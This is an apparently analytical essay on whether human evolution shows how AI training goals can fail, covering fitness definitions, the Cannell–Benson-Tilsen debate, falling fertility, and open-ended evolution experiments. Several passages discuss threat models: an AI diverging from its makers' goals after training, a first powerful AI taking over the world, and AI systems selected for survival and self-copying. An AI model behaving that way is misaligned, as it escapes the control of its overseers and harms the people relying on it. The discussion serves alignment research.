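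In natural populations, selection depends on how many offspring variants leave, not just on whether they reproduce. Most dark moths near Cambridge survived and bred, so they would have passed any reasonable minimal criterion. The dark form still nearly disappeared, because dark moths left fewer offspring than pale ones.

Lehman and Stanley's description fits better when organisms do not compete directly. Fast-breeding bacteria do not drive elephants extinct, because the two occupy different niches. Each lineage only has to reproduce well enough to persist. A single population can therefore be under strong pressure to leave more offspring, while the tree of life as a whole looks like a collection of every lineage that has met this threshold.

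Competition can also create variety. Birch describes models in which selection drives a population to a point where fitness is at a minimum, because every animal is competing with others just like itself. Variants on either side of the common type then do better, and the population splits into diverging lines. Selection for more offspring produces the new forms here, and a criterion that let everything pass would not have pushed the lines apart.

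### Fitness as the strength of selection

Kaj Sotala reached a similar conclusion while criticising the alignment lesson. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), he disputes the premise that evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness. In his view, evolution selects for different traits in different environments, and fitness measures how strongly it selects for them.

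Sotala illustrates this with an imaginary breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths, each carrying two copies of a colour gene. Of these 200 copies, 120 are the pale version and 80 are the dark version. He lets all the pale moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. Each breeding moth passes on 100 copies. The next generation has 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones, so the pale version has a fitness of 5,400/120 = 45 and the dark version has a fitness of 2,600/80 = 32.5. These fitness values reflect how much the breeder favours pale moths, but it would be odd to say that he was breeding for fitness. Sotala points out that the arithmetic is the same if hungry birds, rather than a breeder, determine which moths breed.

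Sotala also describes cases in which selection reverses itself. Some bacteria produce a toxin that kills their competitors, along with an antidote. Once only immune bacteria are left, making the toxin wastes energy, and bacteria that stop making it spread. After the toxin has gone, making the antidote wastes energy too. When no bacteria are immune any longer, making the toxin becomes an advantage again. Sotala concludes that selection is not optimising any single thing here. An engineer who trains a program to classify pictures would not keep changing what counts as a correct answer, so Sotala expects training to pass on its goal more reliably than evolution did.

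Sotala's main idea is older than the debate about AI. *Concepts of fitness and selection* compares four definitions of fitness and argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under all of them, so the basic theory of evolution can be stated without mentioning fitness. Gardner's account of the Price equation uses the opposite vocabulary, calling the trait z the "character under selection" and fitness w the "target of selection". They disagree only about whether to think of z or w as evolution's objective, not about the mathematics.

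A reply under Sotala's post gives a reason to choose w. Its author agrees that "fitness is the objective" is sloppy shorthand, but argues that the favoured traits are not arbitrary. A breeder can choose pale or dark moths on a whim and then arrange for them to have more offspring, whereas in the wild the state of the trees determines which colour is favoured.

The reply can be tested. If soot blackens the trees, the breeder keeps choosing pale moths, while in the wild dark moths begin to spread. Unlike "paleness", the rule "whatever helps moths survive and reproduce here" predicts this reversal. Fitness therefore explains something that a list of selected traits leaves out. But fitness need not increase over time, as the hawk-dove game shows.

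The reply also compares evolution to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which learned partly by playing against itself. The goal was always to win, but a tactic that beat weak early versions stopped being rewarded once later versions learned to defend against it. Sotala answers that AlphaGo's training consistently shaped it towards one goal, whereas selection gave humans many motives, some only distantly related to having children. He compares the bacteria to a program that is rewarded for winning until it wins consistently, and then for losing.

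The bacteria do not quite fit that comparison. Making the toxin is more like a tactic than like winning, because the bacteria that spread at each stage are still those that leave more descendants. Sotala's argument is stronger when applied to the minds evolution produced. No ancestor of humans received a signal representing fitness, the way AlphaGo received one for winning.

Another commenter questions the contrast with machine learning, asking why a neural network's error should count as a real objective when each step of training only reduces the error on the current batch of data. This is a fair point about single steps. Over a whole run, however, the batches usually come from one collection of data that the engineers chose, while organisms partly create the conditions that determine their fitness.

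Sotala and the reply agree on a good deal. Sotala distinguishes two versions of the argument from evolution. The weaker one is that a drive that once increased fitness will keep operating after it stops doing so, so an AI trained to pursue something in one context may not pursue it in another. He accepts this version but rejects the stronger one, that the human case gives good reason to expect an AI to depart from its training goal almost beyond recognition. The reply argues that the weaker version is the whole argument and is enough for a sharp left turn, because abstract drives such as curiosity can lead to completely new behaviour when the world changes.

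### What each lesson needs

The open-endedness lesson depends on evolution having had no final product as a goal, and none of the biologists' arguments undermines that. Supporters of the lesson can accept that moths and elephants compete to leave more descendants, because the lesson doesn't require reproduction to be only a threshold that organisms must meet.

Lehman and Stanley need to be careful with the stronger claim that any fixed goal would end innovation, since competition to leave descendants has not ended it. They can reply that this competition, like novelty, favours no fixed region of the search space, because an organism's fitness depends on what else is alive. But then their argument applies only to goals that favour a fixed region, and does not show that engineers should avoid competitive scores.

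A local, shifting selection pressure is enough to support both the claim that misalignment is possible and the mechanism behind it. Explaining the taste for sugar requires only that, over many generations, people who got more energy left more offspring. Energy need not have been an advantage throughout the history of life, and mean fitness need not have risen. The mismatch between sweetness and energy can be described without calling fitness the objective of evolution.

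The claim that we should expect misalignment in AI depends more on how constant the selection pressure was. Yudkowsky has described inclusive fitness as an "outer loss function" (loss is the error that training reduces). If he is right, evolution optimized for one simple measure for billions of years without producing a creature that cared about it, which is discouraging for engineers. If the pressure kept changing, the changes might explain the failure, and an AI trained on a constant measure might do better.

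But a constant environment does not remove the problem. In the forager example, the available foods stayed the same for 300 generations, and selection still favoured neither the sweetness-seekers nor the energy-seekers. Nor would a constant environment have given any animal a direct sense of its future descendants. Selection did better with things that parents can see and hear, such as whether their child is safe. Sotala's hope for AI is therefore more convincing for goals that a system can recognise directly and that training separates from their proxies.

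Whether humans are an example of failure also depends on the standard used. Most people have far fewer descendants than they could, but they may still act almost entirely in line with the wants that selection gave them.

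## How far humans depart from what selection favoured

The alignment lesson assumes that humans pursue something other than what selection favoured. Writers who dispute this often talk past each other, because the assumption contains four separate questions:

- Do people value fitness as such?
- Did their drives increase fitness in the conditions in which they evolved?
- Do those drives increase it now?
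- If not, will selection restore the match?

Each answer implies something different for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI that leaves training, meets unfamiliar conditions and acts on its learned goals for a long time, with nobody able to correct it.

### Whether people value fitness as such

Soares answers with thought experiments. In one, someone offers to replace a person's enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that does the same job by calculation, such as finding safe places to live with plenty of food. The offer includes an adjustment that keeps the person just as attractive to mates. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept if the module did the job better. Soares would refuse, and he doubts that people who refuse do so after estimating how many grandchildren they would have. A harsher version, in which the person dies at once and their atoms go into a machine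 that spreads their genes as effectively as possible, would be close to ideal for someone who cared only about fitness.

He also asks what parents value in their children. If the children could move their minds into computers and no longer needed DNA, their parents would probably not feel that almost everything worth caring about was lost.

Ordinary behaviour also departs from what selection favoured. The psychologist Steven Pinker, writing in Discover magazine, noted that people use contraception, adopt unrelated children, take vows of celibacy and watch pornography when they could be looking for a mate. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher, adds that few men are keen to donate sperm. Donating would be one of the easiest ways for a man to have as many descendants as possible.

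Benson-Tilsen makes this point in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a written dialogue with Jacob Cannell, an engineer who thinks human evolution was an alignment success. Cannell replies that some men donate sperm for little or no money, and that a few have committed crimes to father more children. Benson-Tilsen accepts these men as exceptions but thinks there are very few of them. Even these men may want children rather than fitness, since a man can be obsessed with the number of his offspring and indifferent to his nieces.

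Cannell's stronger reply is that valuing fitness directly would be a bad design. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and he thinks a mind that tried to work out how every action affects the spread of its genes would fail miserably. A good design at that power has to use many proxies. This agrees with Tooby and Cosmides, but it explains why people do not value fitness, so it does not show that they do.

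An agent that valued the target itself could drop a proxy that stopped working, just as the energy-seeking forager ignores the sucralose. An AI that resembled humans in valuing the proxy would have no reason to drop it, even if it understood what its makers wanted.

### Whether human drives served fitness in the past

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Cannell argues that Soares criticises one detail of evolution's design and overlooks how well the design scored. On a measure something like the number of gene copies, with a typical great ape species scoring 1, he puts humans above 10,000. The figure is plausible, since there are eight billion people and perhaps 300,000 chimpanzees, a ratio of about 27,000.

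In the dialogue he writes the argument in two lines:

W[T] = opt(W[0], B(W))

E(W[T]) = large

Over the past 10,000 years or so, people have changed the world to suit what human brains want, and human fitness has risen enormously. Cannell concludes that any difference between what human brains want and what increases human fitness had little effect.

Benson-Tilsen objects that an intermediate success does not reveal an agent's final goal. People develop technology for their own reasons, and the power it gives them lets the species make more copies of its DNA for a while. Almost any ambition would have had this effect. A people that wanted only to build cathedrals would still have needed farms, medicine and many stonemasons. Population growth therefore fits both Cannell's view and the view that human wants always differed from fitness but required the same things for a time.

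Cannell also points to the absence of ruins from earlier intelligent species. If intelligence often made a species lose interest in reproducing, archaeologists might have found the remains of intelligent dinosaurs or of cities built by extinct relatives of the elephant. He grants that observers can exist only in a lineage that survived, but other lineages could have failed and left traces. The absence of ruins would be good evidence if many species had become intelligent. But if humans were the first on Earth to do so, there would be no ruins however often intelligence has this effect, and humans would be the only case to judge from.

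The two also disagree about how to measure evolutionary success. Benson-Tilsen argues that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, and that the total number of copies doesn't matter. He imagines a gene A whose carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, although each copy of A makes everyone reproduce slightly less. A spreads to the whole species even if this drives the species extinct. A gene with the opposite effects disappears, although it would have made the species more numerous. By this measure, the human population boom is not evidence of success, because multiplying every human gene by the same factor gives none of them an advantage.

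Cannell answers that a gene that spreads too well dies with its species, so selection between groups and species protects against such genes. Benson-Tilsen does not deny this but thinks the vast majority of the selection that shaped humans took place within the species. The hawk-dove game supports him on the mechanism, since selection in that game lowers the average payoff and nothing stops it.

Comparing people within one society gives better evidence on past drives. In the 1980s the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder studied the Kipsigis, farmers and herders in Kenya, and found that men with more land had more wives and more children. Anthropologists have found a similar link between wealth or rank and family size in many other societies without modern birth control, especially among men. People in these societies who sought land and status were usually also increasing their fitness,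 whether or not they thought of it that way.

Cannell notes that forms of condom go back at least 5,000 years and that many premodern peoples knew of herbal contraceptives. He takes this long history as a sign that knowledge of contraception alone did no great harm to human fitness. The early methods were less reliable than modern ones, and people who relied on children for labour and support in old age had less reason to use them.

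For most of history, humans' evolved drives worked well, as we would expect from selection. The equivalent for an AI would be good behaviour in training. Like the meals foragers ate, that behaviour would not reveal the learned goal.

### Whether the same drives serve fitness now

The big change was the demographic transition, the shift from short lives and large families to long lives and small ones. All populations are following a similar path, though at different stages, according to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025). The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from about five in the 1960s to 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2024.

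The population can boom while this happens because fewer deaths can cause growth even if no one wants more children than before. Suppose women have six children each and two survive to become parents, so the population stays the same size. If medicine and better food then allow five to survive, each generation is two and a half times as large as the last. When women later have only two children and nearly all survive, growth stops. Much of the growth that Cannell counts as alignment therefore reflects the drive to stay alive and keep one's children alive, which still works very well.

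In many countries, the drives that lead to births now produce too few to replace the population. A population with low mortality and no migration needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. In 2024, 131 of 237 countries and areas were below that level, and N-IUSSP's *Did you know?* puts their share of the world's people at 68%. Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?* gives rates ranging from 0.8 births per woman in South Korea to 5.9 in Chad and Somalia.

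Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, argue that world fertility has probably already fallen below replacement, which the UN doesn't expect until 2050. They put the world's replacement level at about 2.20 births per woman, higher than in rich countries because more children die in poor ones. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they adjusted the UN's fertility estimate of 2.23 using recent birth registrations and got 2.19 at most. They admit that this gap is within measurement error and give more weight to the direction of the trend. They expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056, while the UN projects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084.

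These averages do not measure fitness. If the average woman has 1.4 children, the genes of a woman with two are becoming more common. A low average is a problem for Cannell's count of copies but not directly for Benson-Tilsen's measure, which depends on whether people leave fewer descendants than they could, given their opportunities.

In 1986 the demographer Daniel Vining argued that modern societies posed a problem for evolutionary theories of behaviour, because people with more wealth and status tended to have fewer children. This is the reverse of the pattern in societies like that of the Kipsigis.

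Vining's pattern is no longer universal. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall in fertility has been steepest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. They expect richer and better-educated women to have more children than others within each country. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* reports that Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967 who scored higher on tests at military conscription had more children, though a test score is not the same as wealth. But a positive link between status and children would not mean that the drives serve fitness again, because a rich couple with two children could usually raise several more.

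Low fertility might still serve fitness if parents with fewer children gave each a better start and so had more descendants in the long run. In a poor society with high child mortality, two well-fed children can leave more descendants than five hungry ones. Where nearly all children survive, those from small families would need to have larger families themselves. Two children would each need twice as many offspring to produce as many grandchildren as four. But *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* finds that children from small families tend to have small families themselves.

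Another possibility is that people have fewer children because they no longer need extra ones in case some die. This suggests that child deaths should fall before fertility does. Historical records from several countries show this order, but *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* reports that fertility there changed before mortality did. The study cites similar findings from nineteenth-century England and France, so no single adaptive response fits all these cases.

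People still want children. The UN population fund's *State of world population 2025* (2025) argues that millions cannot have as many as they want. It draws on a survey of 14,000 people in 14 countries. Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis* reports that nearly one in five of them expected to have fewer children than they would like, or none. Most people's ideal was two or three.

This supports a milder view than Cannell's, that people don't maximise anything but still want food, safety, a partner and children, even in cities and offices, and that these wants keep the species going. An AI that kept its makers' goals to the same degree might be imperfect but harmless.

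People's desire for children competes with their other wants. Two or three children is close to replacement but far fewer than most couples could raise, and many people give up even the second or third for a career, comfort or a home they can afford. Removing one obstacle may not be enough to raise fertility. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that Singapore committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for the 2026 financial year, after its fertility rate had fallen to a record low of 0.87.

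How much low fertility matters depends on how long it lasts. If the world settled at 1.5 births per woman with a replacement level of 2.1, each generation would be about 71% the size of the one before. Ten generations, or about 300 years, would reduce nine billion people to roughly 310 million. That is still about a thousand times the number of chimpanzees, so Cannell could call it a success, but the population would still be shrinking. Cannell rejects such projections as circular, because they assume a bad future in order to argue for one. Benson-Tilsen replies that people's stated and felt intentions are present evidence, and that they already show people will not pursue fitness as their power grows.

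Benson-Tilsen has the stronger argument in this exchange about motives, but we can't tell from motives alone how far the population will fall. For an AI on one long run, even a modest difference in priorities could matter a great deal, because small sacrifices of human welfare would keep adding up.

### Whether selection will restore the match

Selection continues among people who use contraception. It could work through the sex drive when sex reliably led to children, but it now favours whatever leads people to have children on purpose, such as a strong liking for babies or membership of a religious group that values large families.

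Suppose that 10 women in 100 have three children each, the other 90 average 1.5, and every daughter lives as her mother did. Half the children are girls, and all of them survive. The large-family group then grows by half in each generation while the other shrinks by a quarter:

| Generation | Women in large-family group | Other women | Average births per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 90 | 1.65 |
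| 1 | 15 | 67.5 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 50.6 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 38.0 | 2.21 |

The population shrinks for three generations and then begins to grow again. After about 90 years, the decline has ended without any policy.

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist modelled this process more carefully in 2014. According to the review *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, their model distinguishes between people's preference for a large or small family, which they inherit from their parents, and the lifestyle they adopt, which they can also copy from others. At the start, 80% of the population has a latent preference for small families. When children closely follow their parents, large families eventually predominate. Low fertility can last only if new lifestyles that favour small families keep appearing fast enough to draw people away from their parents' habits.

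In the example above, this could happen if half the daughters of large families switched to having small ones. Each woman with three children would then leave, on average, only 0.75 daughters who also had large families, so the large-family group would also shrink by a quarter in each generation and never take over.

In real families, children's family sizes only loosely follow their parents'. *Cross-National Patterns* cites an early study of the British upper classes that found a correlation of 0.04 to 0.21 between mothers' and daughters' family sizes, where 1 would mean that one exactly predicts the other. In France, *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that the link persists but, after adjusting for social and economic differences, was only half as strong among women born in the 1960s as it had been a generation earlier. Most earlier studies of other rich countries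 found the link stable or growing stronger.

The Price equation gives a rough idea of how fast selection could then work. Suppose women in a population average 1.5 children, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Large families contribute more children, so the selection term is the variance divided by the mean, 1.44/1.5 = 0.96. If the correlation between generations is 0.2 and the spread stays the same, only a fifth of this is passed on, and the average rises by about 0.19 births in a generation. The average would take a little over three generations to return from 1.5 to 2.1 if nothing else changed.

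But other influences on fertility change faster. World fertility fell by 1.1 births between 1990 and 2024, roughly one generation, and selection at this rate is nearly six times too slow to have offset that. Genes also account for only part of the correlation, which includes what children learn from their parents or share with them, such as religion and income. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect only a small rebound in the near future, although they allow that changes in the make-up of the population could alter this. Selection will probably favour higher fertility eventually, but it may take many generations if culture keeps changing.

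Even a complete recovery would not mean that people had come to value fitness. Selection would have replaced some proxies with others that suited the new conditions, and a further change could make those stop working too. The recovery would happen because people who preferred large families left more descendants, without changing the minds of those who preferred small ones.

An AI on a single long run has no later generations. Its makers could take the place of selection by retraining it whenever it went wrong, but only while they could recognise the problem and still had control. Cannell concedes much of this in the dialogue. He says that if the first very capable AI suddenly took over the world, his comparison with the human species would no longer hold, and the situation would instead be like one medieval person gaining control of everything by magic. He guesses that the resulting world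 would have a 50 to 90% chance of doing reasonably well by human fitness, and calls the remaining risk of disaster high.

He considers such a takeover unlikely and expects many AI systems to share power. A population can then serve a goal better than its typical member, because individual departures in different directions cancel out. If each of 100 systems is off target by its own random amount, their average will typically be off by only a tenth as much. But if they all learned the same wrong goal from similar training, averaging doesn't reduce the error. Human fertility is an example of a shared departure, since people in very different countries have moved towards small families together.

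Competition among many AI systems could also bring selection back, but selection would not favour what their makers wanted. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, has argued that humans are "weirdly aligned with natural selection" if one understands natural selection broadly enough. A commenter on *have we really forsaken natural selection* replies that this is a reason to expect AI to eventually be very good at surviving, but not to expect it to do what people tried to train it to do. In a population of AI systems, those that lasted longest and made the most copies of themselves would become more common, whether or not they were useful to humans.

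## Whether the lack of a goal explains evolution's creativity

Lehman and Stanley showed that a badly chosen goal can hold a search back, but not that removing the goal makes a search creative. Something else about evolution could explain its creativity. Testing whether the lack of a goal is responsible requires a definition of creativity that can be checked and a comparison between life and other processes that have no goal.

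### What counts as open-ended

Hughes and colleagues offer a definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as organisms, scientific papers or strategies in a game. An observer who has seen the artifacts up to time t tries to predict the one that will appear at a later time T, and ℓ(t, T) is the size of the observer's error. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

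Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

E stands for the average over random outcomes. Novelty means that however surprising an artifact is, a more surprising one comes later. Learnability means that seeing more artifacts always makes later ones easier to predict. A simple error that meets both conditions is ℓ = T − t. After ten artifacts, the observer's error is 2 on the twelfth, 10 on the twentieth and 20 on the thirtieth. After fifteen, the error on the twentieth drops to 5.

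A television that shows random noise fails the novelty condition, because once the observer has learned what noise looks like, later pictures don't become more surprising. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, it fails the learnability condition, because seeing the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer and the time span. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a machine keeps designing new aircraft. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs surprising and learns from them, but a mouse learns nothing, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight is never surprised. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion simulated tasks, kept surprising people for about a month of training before its new abilities began to level off. Hughes and colleagues call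 such a system finitely open-ended.

Neither condition mentions a goal, and on this definition having no goal is neither necessary nor sufficient for open-endedness. The noisy television has no goal and isn't open-ended. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning during training, and it is the first example of an open-ended system that Hughes and colleagues give. Expert players kept finding its new strategies surprising and kept learning from them.

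The definition also treats a new shade of moth and the first eye as the same kind of event if they surprise the observer equally. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, separates three kinds of novelty by how much of our description of a system each one forces us to change:

- Exploratory novelty fits the existing description, like a vertebrate with a few more vertebrae than its relatives.
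- Expansive novelty adds something new of a familiar kind, like a species that can live in a niche closed to the rest of its genus.
- Transformational novelty needs a new concept. Taylor's examples include winged flight, vision and the major transitions, in which separate individuals, such as single cells, combine into a larger one.

Exploratory novelty can last practically forever. A stretch of DNA only 1,000 letters long has about 10⁶⁰² possible sequences, far more than evolution could ever try. Taylor therefore asks whether a system is effectively open-ended, meaning that it won't run out of novelty in any period that matters, rather than whether it is infinite.

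Major transitions are more likely to run out. *Open-Ended Evolution*, by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, describes a 2015 workshop in York where Guillaume Beslon argued that each transition produces larger organisms in smaller populations, in which beneficial mutations are less likely to spread. David Ackley extended the argument to its limit, a population of one organism that lives forever. If they are right, Recursive's claim that evolution has no ceiling is false for major transitions, the most impressive kind of novelty, at least on a finite planet.

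### How complexity can grow without selection for it

Stephen Jay Gould, whom Lehman and Stanley cite, argued in his 1996 book Full House that life can become more complex without anything pushing it towards complexity. The first organisms were about as simple as a living thing can be, so their descendants could not become much simpler. They could become more complex, and some did.

In a random walk with a floor, the average height rises even though nothing selects for height. Suppose that a lineage starts at height 0, and that each step takes it up or down by 1 with equal chance, except that from 0 it can only go up. After n steps, the average height of many such lineages is about √(2n/π), which is about 80 after 10,000 steps and 160 after 40,000. The lowest heights are still the most common. After 10,000 steps, half the lineages are below 67, while the highest of 1,000 lineages will usually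 be above 300. Gould thought the history of life looked like this, with bacteria near the floor and a thin tail of elephants and humans.

If some force drove all lineages towards complexity, simple organisms should have become rare, but bacteria are as successful as ever. This rules out a universal drive but not selection for complexity in particular lineages, such as predators and prey that keep improving against each other. Complexity is also hard to measure. *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) cites a review of animal evolution that, for this reason, recommended "emphatic agnosticism" about any trend.

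The geneticist Michael Lynch gives a reason why complexity might grow even when it is slightly harmful. Selection reliably removes a harmful mutation only if the harm is greater than roughly 1/(2N), where N is the effective size of the breeding population. If N is 10,000, a common estimate for our ancestors, the threshold is one in 20,000. A piece of surplus DNA that reduces offspring by one in a million is far below that threshold, so it can spread by chance. In a bacterial population of a hundred million, selection would remove it. On this account, large organisms collected spare genes and other surplus DNA because selection was too weak to remove them, and later mutations made some of this DNA useful.

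Gould and Lynch both support the claim that evolution did not aim at complexity. However, they focus on how much complexity there is and explain less about why complex structures work so well. A random walk can make an organism more complicated, but an eye that focuses light also needs selection to keep the changes that improve its focus.

### Sixty thousand generations in a flask

Since the late 1980s, the microbiologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues have kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all from the same ancestral strain, in flasks of weak glucose solution. Every day they move 1% of each population into a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can later revive to compete against its descendants. Fitness in this experiment is the ratio of two competitors' growth rates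 when they share a flask.

Twenty years earlier, according to the 2019 review *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a biologist might have expected the bacteria to reach their best possible fitness after a few thousand generations, since their environment stays the same. Two curves fit the first 50,000 generations fairly well, and only one of them has a ceiling:

w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

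Here w is fitness compared with the ancestor, and t is the number of generations. The first curve cannot exceed 1.7007, while the second, a power law, slows down but has no upper limit.

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues extended the test to 60,000 generations in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015). They ran more than 1,100 competitions, using only nine of the populations because their standard method no longer worked on the other three.

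| Generations | Gain predicted with a ceiling | Gain predicted by the power law | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

All nine populations improved in both periods. The gains were clearly too large for the curve with a ceiling and, if anything, slightly too large for the power law. The power law rises so slowly that it predicts a fitness of only about 2.25 after a million generations. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection*, a simple model reproduces this curve by assuming that each beneficial mutation helps less in a fitter bacterium, and that lineages with different beneficial mutations compete with each other.

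A good fit over 60,000 generations does not prove that there is no ceiling, and the shape of the curve could depend on how fitness is calculated. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, show that two common ways of calculating fitness from such competitions, per generation and per daily cycle, can rank the same mutants differently. Both measures agree on which of two competitors is winning, so the bacteria are improving by either measure. *The stagnation paradox* points out that winning a competition is different from thriving alone. When grown separately, the evolved bacteria produced fewer but larger cells than their ancestor.

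The experiment still counts against the claim that any fixed goal ends innovation. Selection in the flasks has favored much the same thing throughout, and the bacteria have kept getting better at it. But nearly all of this improvement is what Taylor calls exploratory novelty. Eleven of the twelve populations have evolved better ways to live on the same sugar, while the other has also evolved the ability to feed on citrate.

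### Replaying the tape

The solution in the flasks has always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot take in when oxygen is present. Only one of the twelve populations has evolved to live on it, and that took more than 30,000 generations. Bacteria in that population were using citrate by generation 31,500, and their numbers rose sharply.

Gould thought in 1989 that rewinding the tape of life and playing it again would produce entirely different creatures. Lenski's group used its frozen samples to try this on a small scale. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested two explanations for how citrate use evolved. Either it needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or it needed an ordinary mutation in bacteria that earlier mutations had prepared. They revived bacteria from different points in the population's history and waited for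 citrate users to appear again.

Only bacteria from later generations evolved the ability to use citrate. The researchers found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor or 9 trillion cells from samples of the first 15,000 generations. They concluded that some preparatory mutation had arisen by generation 20,000. Citrate use therefore depended on the population's history, and rerunning the experiment from the beginning would probably not have produced it in the same time.

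In a 2016 study, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich gave *E. coli* long periods with citrate and little else to live on, and obtained 46 separate citrate-using strains, some within about a dozen generations and others within 100. This is compatible with the replays, which tested what happens under the conditions of Lenski's experiment, but it shows that the bacteria were always close to evolving the ability. Selecting directly for citrate use produced it hundreds of times faster than selecting for growth on glucose did. This agrees with Lehman and Stanley's view that objectives work for modest goals, and shows how much slower evolution can be without direction when the target is close.

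The flask experiments suggest that some results of evolution are repeatable and others are not. All the populations became fitter along similar curves, but whether a particular new trait evolved could depend on what had happened earlier. According to Taylor and colleagues, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry took a similar view of the major transitions in evolution, seeing them as events that could easily not have happened. If life evolved again, it might reliably produce fitter organisms without producing multicellular bodies, let alone minds.

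### Artificial worlds that stop innovating

Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a block of computer memory in which programs copied themselves. The copies contained occasional errors, and the programs competed for space and processor time. Ray did not score the programs on anything. Parasites soon evolved that used other programs' copying instructions, and then other programs evolved resistance to the parasites.

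Ray reports in *Evolution of Complexity* that after a long and rich period, Tierra always enters "permanent evolutionary stasis". According to an analysis also titled *Tierra*, the system's adaptations rarely involved new information even before that. In a later version that ran on a network of computers, Ray started with organisms made of two kinds of "cell" and saw a third evolve, which he took as the first sign of the growth in complexity he was looking for.

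Bedau and colleagues developed a way to compare such worlds with life. They give every component, such as a genotype or a family of fossil animals, a counter that goes up for as long as the component exists. The sum of all counters is the cumulative activity, the number of components is the diversity, and the mean activity is the cumulative activity divided by the diversity. Cumulative activity rises as existing components persist and new ones appear. If three families have existed for 10, 20 and 30 million years, the cumulative activity is 60, the diversity is 3 and the mean activity is 20. If all three last another 10 million years and two new families appear at the start of that time, the counters read 20, 30, 40, 10 and 10. The cumulative activity is then 110, the diversity 5 and the mean activity 22.

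They applied this to records of up to 7,111 fossil families and to two simple artificial worlds, Evita and Bugs. In Evita, a relative of Tierra, programs could improve only by copying themselves faster. In Bugs, simulated creatures walked around on small patches of food. To check that adaptation mattered, they also ran a version of each world in which births and deaths happened at random.

Cumulative activity and diversity in the fossil record rose faster than linearly from the Cambrian period to the present. Neither artificial world showed any long-term trend. In Bugs, three big improvements came early, followed by random drift among equally good strategies. There were more than 10³¹ possible genotypes, but the environment left little room for improvement because each food patch had only nine squares, and the best a creature could do was to visit all nine in turn.

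The comparison has weak points. Newer fossils are more plentiful than older ones, which exaggerates the rise. Mean activity among the fossils also stopped growing after the Permian period, about 250 million years ago, so the later increase came mainly from the number of families. Bedau and colleagues also noticed that the fossil curve resembles the early part of the Bugs curve, before the improvements ended. Life on Earth may not have reached the stage where improvements end.

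In 1998, Bedau, Snyder and Packard turned the method into a test that sorts systems into three classes: no adaptive activity, bounded activity and unbounded activity. According to *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022), a system in the unbounded class must keep producing lasting new traits while either its diversity or its mean activity keeps growing. The fossil record met the criteria for unbounded activity, but Echo, a more elaborate artificial world, did not.

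Other worlds have since passed the test, which has made it look less convincing. Geb, a world of competing creatures by the computer scientist Alastair Channon, was the first to pass, but he reported that the behaviours it evolves become harder and harder for people to see. Maley, in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, built toy models that passed, and their "underwhelming success" convinced him that open-endedness must involve more than the test measures. Channon noted at York that if selection favours longer strings of ones and zeros, and strings can grow, new adaptations will appear forever and none will be interesting.

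Avida, a later relative of Tierra, is a less clear case. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* groups it with Tierra among the worlds that "ultimately peter out". But Taylor and colleagues mention early results in which fitness in Avida kept rising without approaching a limit, as it did in Lenski's bacteria. Fitness can evidently keep rising in a world that has mostly stopped producing anything new.

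Tierra, Evita and Bugs had no goal beyond survival and replication, and neither did life on Earth. The lack of a goal therefore cannot explain why life kept innovating and these systems stopped. It may still be necessary, or at least helpful, as the maze experiments suggest. Lehman and Stanley claim no more than this in their more careful statements, and Soros and Stanley used Chromaria to try to find the other conditions needed.

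### Scale, chemistry and other organisms

The simplest alternative explanation is that evolution had vastly more time and space. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 how much computation it would take to repeat what the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries did. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, most as small as nematode worms, and that each brain did the equivalent of about 10⁴ operations a second. That makes 10²⁵ operations a second, or on the order of 10⁴¹ over about a billion years (a few times 10¹⁶ seconds).

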